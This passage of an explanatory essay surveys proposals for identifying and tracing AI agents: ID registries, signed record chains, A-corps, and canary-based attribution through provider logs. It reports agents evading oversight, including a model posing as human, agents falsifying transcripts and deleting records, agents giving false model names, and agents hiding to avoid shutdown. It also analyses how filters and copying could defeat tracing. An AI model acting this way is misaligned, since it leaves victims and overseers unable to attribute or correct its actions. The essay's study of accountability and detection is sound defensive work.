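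A signing key can also protect the record of what an agent did. *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) proposes giving each agent a permanent Agent-ID, tied to an Owner-ID for the person or organisation accountable for it. Each signed record of an action would include a fingerprint of the record before it. If someone deleted or changed a record, the fingerprint in the next one would no longer match. This would expose the kind of deletion that some ExploitGym agents wanted to make, as long as the agent didn't control the key.

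An attacker who gets the key can produce valid-looking records in the agent's name, and Hood accepts that the chain doesn't protect against this. The remedy is to revoke the agent's ID, after which verifiers should treat its new records as suspect. Records from before the revocation remain valid, presumably including any the attacker forged.

Hood's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a type of working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It has no formal standing there, and the June version was due to expire on 3 December 2026. Web Bot Auth is further along and has an IETF working group, but it is meant to identify the operator's key, not a particular agent.

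In the United States, NIST took comments on its February concept paper until April. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's description of a conference session on NIST's plans. By November, NIST's cybersecurity centre had published a summary of the comments and was accepting further feedback on a rolling basis, but had not yet drafted a project description, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page calls AI "SI", short for "Super Intelligence"). On NIST's blog, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) makes the case for identity, and the later *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) covers principles for systems that manage it.

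PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said in August that government agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity. For now, even if an agent tried to show an ID, often nobody would be equipped to read it.

### An agent that would rather not be identified

| Proposal | Who holds the key | What discourages lending the ID | What happens to an agent without one |
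|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, 2024 | Usually the company running the system | Damage to the ID's record | Sites admit it, perhaps with limits |
| Hadfield and colleagues | Not specified | The ID leads to the registered principal | Each counterparty decides |
| Arbel and colleagues | An AI manager | The company behind the ID could lose its property | Businesses would have to refuse it, if the law required IDs |

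An agent may not need to borrow an ID if another agent will act for it. Chan and colleagues compare this to an adult buying alcohol for a minor, where the shop checks a genuine ID but doesn't know who will get the alcohol. They think such transfers would be difficult to prevent or even track.

Copying raises a different problem, because a copy may be entitled to its own ID. Hadfield and colleagues say a registry should track agents as they split, multiply and merge, whether they last for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. They don't explain how it would detect unreported copies. An agent could get a clean record by copying itself, registering the copy as new and letting the old ID lapse, unless registration cost something or the registry recognised the principal.

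An agent's principal is harder to identify when people run agents on their own machines. Chan and colleagues suggest providing IDs for these agents through a service like Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues security certificates to websites. This would keep hobbyists from being locked out of websites, but if the service never checked who was requesting an ID, an evasive agent could easily get pseudonyms.

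The biggest gap is that a rule for agents applies only to visitors that a site recognises as agents. Mythos 5 presented itself to the maintainers as a human user, so they wouldn't have applied a rule that agents must show ID. The 2024 paper proposes requiring ID from anyone who fails a CAPTCHA or similar test. It describes this as an interim measure, since software was already getting past CAPTCHAs in 2024, until there is more robust "proof of personhood", which would let people show that they are human without giving their names. That would largely close the gap, but it would require humans to prove they are human.

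### Giving an agent something to lose

A registry can punish an agent's owner, but it gives the agent no reason to keep its ID. Arbel and colleagues try to give it one with the *Algorithmic Corporation*, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, which would provide the "thin" identity that links an action to a human.

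The owners would give a master key to an AI manager. The manager could spend the A-corp's money and issue limited tokens to other AIs, allowing one to inspect network settings, for example, and another to spend up to $100. Legally, anything an AI did under the A-corp's credential would be the A-corp's own act, even if the AI had exceeded its instructions. Investigators could trace a token back to the master key and then to the owners.

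"Thick" identity, meaning a lasting agent with coherent goals, is supposed to emerge from the manager's incentives. An agent needs resources to pursue any goal, if only the computing power to keep running, and the A-corp would hold them. A manager that gave the master key to an AI with different goals could lose everything, with no legal remedy. It should therefore share control only with AIs that share its goals, and supervise the others. A-corps that choose badly would run out of money and disappear. The survivors would tend to act like single agents, and courts could deter them by threatening their property, without deciding how many AIs each one contained.

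This reverses the usual advice about keys, because the agent holds the key and has a strong reason to guard it. Escaping would also be less attractive, because an escaped copy would be "unbanked", in the paper's term, with no assets of its own, and sellers of computing power would prefer a customer they could sue.

The argument applies only to agents that care about what happens after their current task. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in volunteered for experiments likely to end their runs. Property would deter such agents only if they had some use for it later. Arbel and colleagues expect competition to favour AIs that care about their A-corp's future, which is plausible over many years but doesn't help much with the first generation.

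Another difficulty is that the property ultimately belongs to the human owners, who could pay it all out to themselves as dividends and close the company. The paper concedes this in a footnote, but replies that owners of a successful A-corp might find it worthwhile to pay the AIs a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the assets on their own goals. How much an agent has to lose would then depend on the owners' generosity.

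The most obvious objection concerns liability. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than they invested. Suppose an A-corp can gain $20,000 from a shortcut that has a one in ten chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000, so it shouldn't take the shortcut. But if the A-corp has only $50,000, that is the most it can lose, so its expected loss is $5,000. The shortcut is worth taking financially unless the A-corp has at least $200,000.

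The paper responds that courts already make owners pay personally when a company has too little capital or serves as a cover for fraud, and that owners who direct a crime or act negligently would get no protection. It allows for stricter rules if experience shows a need for them. It also argues that making owners pay deters nobody when they couldn't have prevented the harm. That's a reasonable point about deterrence, but it leaves the victim to bear most of the loss. Compulsory insurance or a minimum amount of capital would address this more directly.

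Hadfield and colleagues are cautious about legal personhood for a similar reason. People could evade liability by shifting it onto an agent, and existing law on accidents, property and companies may make a new kind of legal person unnecessary. Legislators may test the idea anyway. In August, Argentina's Congress was considering a proposal from President Javier Milei for companies of this type, and Delaware had a similar proposal.

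An evasive operator could also set up a new A-corp for each job. Arbel and colleagues answer briefly that registration and capital would cost money each time. Those costs would work like the dues that Friedman and Resnick's newcomers pay, so they would have to be high enough to deter operators from doing this. Arbel and colleagues promise a fuller reply about criminals who switch identities, but their chapter of objections doesn't contain one.

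### Privacy, friction and unregulated channels

An ID that works well is also useful for surveillance. Chan and colleagues point out that even an ID without a name attached could reveal its user through the times and details of the agent's activities. Advertisers could track an ID from site to site, as they do now with cookies, and try to influence the agent's purchases. Companies could rank people by their agents' records and unfairly refuse service to some of them. A government could force a provider to say who was behind an ID.

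The proposers mostly respond to privacy concerns by saying that a system should collect little information and rarely disclose it. Hadfield and colleagues rely on pseudonyms, escrow and due process. These seem to offer good protection against prying businesses, but less against a government that controls its courts, because the registry would still hold the link between agent and person. Hood suggests that owners who want to keep activities separate could use several Agent-IDs under separate Owner-IDs, which would help a fraudster as much as someone hiding a medical condition.

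Arbel and colleagues compare their scheme to a credit card, where the merchant sees that the card is valid and the bank knows who the customer is. They write that counterparties ordinarily needn't learn the owner's name. But they also want changes of ownership recorded publicly, and say that A-corps would publicly tie AIs' actions to known humans. A public register of owners would give much less privacy than a bank does.

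They also say that people acting for themselves would face no new checks, since only agents would need credentials. This is true as long as agents identify themselves as agents. If many pose as people, sites will want everyone to prove they're human, and Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that identity systems can create friction for people who have to prove they aren't AIs. Limiting IDs to consequential actions, as most of these authors recommend, would make these checks less frequent. Few people would object to an extra check before moving $80,000, but they might object to one before reading the news.

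Strict rules could also push agents towards places that don't have any. Hadfield and colleagues worry most about cryptocurrency, because an agent can use it without an identity check and nobody can reverse a payment. They say extending banks' identity rules across the whole economy would be onerous, so they would start with the models, which developers could train to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human had explicitly told them to use it.

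That might work for most agents on hosted models, though the incidents in July showed that agents don't always behave as trained. It would work less well for models that people can download and alter. Arbel and colleagues cite a version of OpenAI's open model from which other developers had removed most of the safeguards. An agent built on a model like that would still need to buy computing power, so they would pressure the sellers by making access to computing and to American markets depend on registration. This would have little effect on an operator who already owned the computers until the agent tried to deal with a business that checked for registration.

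## Tracing an agent through the content it reads

An agent that never shows an ID still has to read things to do its job. If it runs on a hosted model, most of what it reads ends up in the provider's log, next to an account. Chocron and colleagues use this to trace agents without any help from the agent or its operator. Somebody plants a distinctive signal, called a *canary*, in content the agent is about to read, and the provider then looks for that signal in its log. It works like this:

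1. A victim reports an agent to an *authority*, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. The authority plants canaries where the agent will read them, and notes when it does.
2. The authority sends the canaries and a narrow time window to every provider that takes part.
3. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window and ranks the ones that match.
4. The provider warns or suspends the account behind a match, or passes the match to the authority for investigation.

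Planting a canary is easiest when the agent accepts messages. A scam agent reads its victim's replies, for example, so the authority can include a canary in one. An agent that picks its own targets is harder to reach, because the authority has to guess where it will go next and plant canaries there in advance, and the agent will never read them if the guess is wrong.

### Codes and properties

A *lexical canary* is an exact string, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a message to customer support. Searching for one is quick, and a long random code almost never appears by chance. When operators weren't trying to hide, the provider found every code that reached the model. Some codes don't reach the model, because an agent may summarise a page before its main model sees it, or mishear a code over the phone.

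An operator who is trying to hide can destroy lexical canaries by rewording the content. Against such operators, Chocron and colleagues use *semantic canaries*, which are properties of the content's meaning, style or structure, such as a caller's anxious tone or a page's resemblance to a government website. A semantic canary can survive rewording, but the provider needs a classifier to recognise it, and plenty of innocent content has the same property.

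A single property, such as an anxious caller, isn't enough to identify an agent, so the provider looks for a combination. Under the *m-of-k rule*, the authority plants *k* properties, and a session matches if the classifier finds at least *m* of them.

Suppose the authority has a list of 30 properties that a conversation might have, and draws five at random: the victim sounds anxious, is in a hurry, distrusts banks, struggles with technology and keeps mentioning a daughter. A police officer works all five into replies to a scam agent. A session matches if it has at least four. The scammer's software rewords each message before the model sees it, which removes any sign of hurry, but the other four survive, so the session matches. At the same moment, an airline's agent is talking to an anxious customer who is in a hurry. That session has only two of the five, so it doesn't match.

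### Why the list can be public

The scammer may know all 30 properties, and that the authority drew five of them and needs four. But the scammer doesn't know which of the 142,506 possible sets of five the authority drew.

To see why this matters, suppose each property appears in 20% of ordinary conversations, independently of the others. The chance that an ordinary conversation has at least four of the five is

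5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.7%

The scammer can't run this test without knowing the five properties. To be sure of avoiding a match, they would have to drop every conversation that has any four of the 30 properties. About 88% of ordinary conversations do, so the scammer would lose most of their victims and make little money.

Chocron and colleagues measured the same effect with real classifiers. When they set the provider's test strictly enough to match only 0.2% of unmarked conversations, an operator who used the broader test had to discard 84% of them. The figure was 46% for web pages and 43% for hacking sessions.

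The secret draw gives less protection against an operator who removes properties from everything the agent reads. In the example, the match fails if two of the five drawn properties disappear. By the formula in Chocron and colleagues' appendix, removing a fixed half of the list would make the match fail about 84% of the time. To be certain of this, the operator would have to remove 27 of the 30.

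The scheme therefore also has to ensure that removing properties makes the agent worse at its task, so each property should carry information the task requires. A scam agent that can't tell that its victim is anxious and distrusts banks will be worse at scamming. The properties should also be ordinary and about equally common, so that none stands out as one the agent can remove with little loss.

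Removal hurts an agent's performance more on some tasks than on others. A scam agent needs to know its victim's mood, but an agent that collects email addresses can work almost as well if a filter makes a charity's page read like a shop's.

### Three tests

Chocron and colleagues tested semantic canaries in three settings. The first used conversations written by a small language model, with canaries in the human's messages. The second used web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In the third, an agent tried to break into fifteen purpose-built practice websites and find a hidden string in each.

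The table shows results with five canaries per session. "Recovered" is the share of marked sessions that matched, and a false match is an unmarked session that matched.

| | Web pages | Conversations | Hacking sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries needed for a match | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Recovered, no filter | 96.9% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Recovered after general rewording | 96.2% | 83.1% | 92.9% |
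| Recovered after rewriting by a filter that knew the list | 93.9% | 19.2% | 71.4% |
| False matches | 10.6% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

Filtering was least effective on web pages because they repeat their purpose in menus, headings and text, so a filter that changes one mention leaves others. A conversation may show a property in only one message, so five canaries in a conversation are close to useless against an operator who knows the list.

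Planting more canaries improves recovery. In one test with nine canaries in each conversation, the informed filter reduced recovery only from 100% to 84.7%. *Canary-Based Attribution of AI Agents under Paraphrasing Attacks*, an unsigned follow-up with 200 synthetic chats and a simple keyword detector, found a similar benefit on a smaller scale. When the detector required two matches, planting three canaries instead of two raised recovery after rewording from 47.5% to 78.5%.

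Chocron and colleagues also measured the informed filter's side effects on the agent's work, but mostly in separate runs with more canaries, so these figures don't correspond to the recovery rates in the table. In the conversations with nine canaries, the filter lost 28% of names and 27% of numbers, and made messages about twice as long. In the hacking test, it lowered the agent's success rate from 39% to 17% with six canaries and from 31% to 9% with seven. The agent succeeded 46% of the time on unmarked sites.

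With five canaries, the hacking agent succeeded in seven of 28 attempts (25%) behind the filter and six of 28 (21%) without it. Evasion can hurt an agent's performance, but there is no evidence that it did in the runs where five canaries failed.

The recovery rates may also be too high. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more data, and the researchers did not compare them at equal length. The hacking results are the least certain. The 96.4% recovery rate is 27 of 28 sessions, the false-match rate comes from only 150 sessions, and the researchers chose the detector's sensitivity after seeing how different settings performed.

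### One guilty session among 100,000

A false-match rate of 1.5% can produce many false matches, because a large provider may have to search many sessions. If 100,000 sessions are active in the time window and one of them belongs to the agent the authority is looking for, about 1,500 of the others would also match.

| Setting | Rule | Innocent sessions that match | Chance that the right session matches |
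|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 10,600 | 96.9% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 1,500 | 96.4% |
| Hacking sessions | 4 of 5 | 3,600 | 96.4% |
| Web pages, stricter | 6 of 7 | 230 | 76.7% |
| Conversations, stricter | 6 of 9 | 200 | 79.0% |
| Hacking sessions, stricter | 7 of 7 | 1,800 | 96.9% |

Under the looser rule for conversations, a matching session has about a 1 in 1,560 chance of being the right one. Under the stricter rule, the chance is about 1 in 250, but about one time in five the right session isn't among the matches. A provider that automatically suspended every match would cut off 200 innocent customers while trying to catch one scammer.

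The result is much more useful as a shortlist. A reviewer can read 200 sessions, and one in which an agent is persuading a pensioner to hand over her savings should stand out. Chocron and colleagues intend the matches to be reviewed in this way before anyone acts on them.

The authority could also plant a fresh set of canaries and search again. Fewer than one of the 200 innocent sessions would match twice if false matches were independent, but they probably aren't, because a long, varied session is more likely to match any set of canaries. The right session would also have to match both times, and the chance of that is about 62%, compared with 79% for a single search.

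Cryptographic codes largely avoid the problem of false matches. In *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) hid such codes in documents that a thief might feed to a hosted model, and found no false matches in 800 trials on unmarked text. Their most robust version survived 97% of the time when an adversary altered the characters without rewriting the text, but a full rewrite defeated it. An authority therefore has to choose between codes that almost never implicate an innocent customer and properties that are more likely to survive a determined operator.

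### When the provider can't or won't look

If an operator runs the model on their own computers, there is no provider to ask. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warn that sophisticated attacks could come from open models on private machines, and note that attackers already spread their work across several models and companies. A canary search might then find only the part of an attack that read the marked content, and would find nothing if the provider running that part refused to search.

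Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider is honest and separate from the operator. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was both provider and operator, so it would have had to search its internal tests for evidence against itself. A less scrupulous company could have reported no match, and Hugging Face couldn't have checked.

A provider willing to help can search only the data it has kept. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Anthropic normally deletes developers' inputs and its models' outputs within 30 days. For some customers it stores neither, except when needed for legal reasons or to combat misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* made 30 days' storage compulsory for its most capable models from June 2026. Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months later, after businesses objected, according to CX Today's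 *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

In Raz and colleagues' method, the provider receives in advance what it needs to recognise the codes and checks each document before the model reads it, so it doesn't need stored logs. The provider can also block a document that contains a code. In a simulated ransomware attack, blocking stopped the attacker's software before it encrypted any files. But the provider has to check every customer's documents all the time, whereas Chocron and colleagues' search covers only a short window after a complaint.

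Either way, the provider examines content from people who have done nothing wrong. Chocron and colleagues have the provider run the search itself, so the authority never sees unrelated sessions, and they want every request authorised and logged. As with ID registries, these safeguards protect less well against a government, which could plant canaries on a banned newspaper's website and demand to know whose agents had read it.

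The account a search finds may also belong to another victim. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) describes a security experiment where some agents used session files from neighbouring trials. The log recorded their actions under those trials, so one agent wrongly appeared to have obeyed a malicious instruction. A canary search would similarly identify the wrong party if an agent ran on a stolen account.

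### Methods that don't need the provider

A victim can learn something about an agent without a provider's help. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that offered attacking agents fake passwords and keys. To get them, an agent had to name its model or write some text, such as a justification for a change. Using both the names and the writing styles, the researchers identified the attacking model, out of fifteen, about 90% of the time. With a separate decoy, they identified the software around the model 92% of the time.

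The researchers then told agents to give a false model name, and the agents did so in 92% of runs. The declared names became nearly useless, but the accuracy of identification by writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. That experiment used six models and one kind of attack, with writing samples from the same decoy. In the main tests, with all fifteen models, writing style alone identified the model correctly only 36% to 54% of the time.

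Agents also gave false names without being told to. In 32% of the main runs, an agent declared at least one false name, usually that of a retired model or a placeholder. Most of these agents also gave their true name in the same run, so they seem more likely to have been guessing what a form would accept than trying to hide.

Identifying the model could help an authority decide which provider to ask first, but it wouldn't identify the account, since thousands of customers may use the same model. It would have helped Hugging Face less, because most of its attackers ran on an unreleased model, and nobody outside OpenAI would have had samples of that model's writing.

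Other decoys have narrower uses. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) describes websites that show each visiting scraper different made-up details. If a chatbot later repeats one of these details, the researchers know which scraper supplied it. Thinkst, which sells decoys, reports in *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) that agents fell for them every time in its own tests. These decoys reveal that an agent is present and can include questions for it, but Thinkst found that at least one agent made up its answer.

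### An agent that evades on its own account

The adversary in Chocron and colleagues' tests is a filter that a human operator places between the outside world and the model. An agent would find it harder to filter its own input, because it normally reads content by sending it to the provider's model, so a canary would already be in the log by the time the agent suspected it. As with removing a watermark, the agent would need help from another system, which would normally leave a trace. Canaries may therefore work better against an agent acting alone than the table suggests, as long as the agent stays on the hosted model.

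An agent could also try to avoid marked content. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attack agent recognised 97% of a set of known decoys when its prompt included clues about them, and 19% when it didn't. Semantic canaries in an ordinary conversation should be harder to spot, but nobody has tested whether an agent would notice them.

*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating incidents that involve several agents, considers an agent that knows investigators will later reconstruct what it did. Such an agent might write innocent-sounding reasons for its actions, or divide the work so that no single agent seems decisive. Canaries would still lead investigators to the session that read the marked content, and then to that session's account. If the agent that planned the attack used a different account, investigators would need other evidence to find that agent.

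A canary search would also be unreliable if an agent could falsify the log of model calls, as some agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified their transcripts. This risk is greatest when a provider runs agents inside its own systems.

If evasion makes an agent less likely to finish its task, that should deter some agents more than others. In the July incidents, agents mostly hid in order to finish a task, so a filter that halved their chance of finishing it would defeat the purpose. An agent trying to avoid shutdown might use the filter anyway. Chocron and colleagues' experiments can't show which agents would use one, because the researchers supplied the filters and no agent had to decide.

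If a search finds the right session, the provider can read the operator's instructions and perhaps some of the agent's reasoning. These may show whether anyone told the agent to hide, which a victim can't tell from the attack alone.
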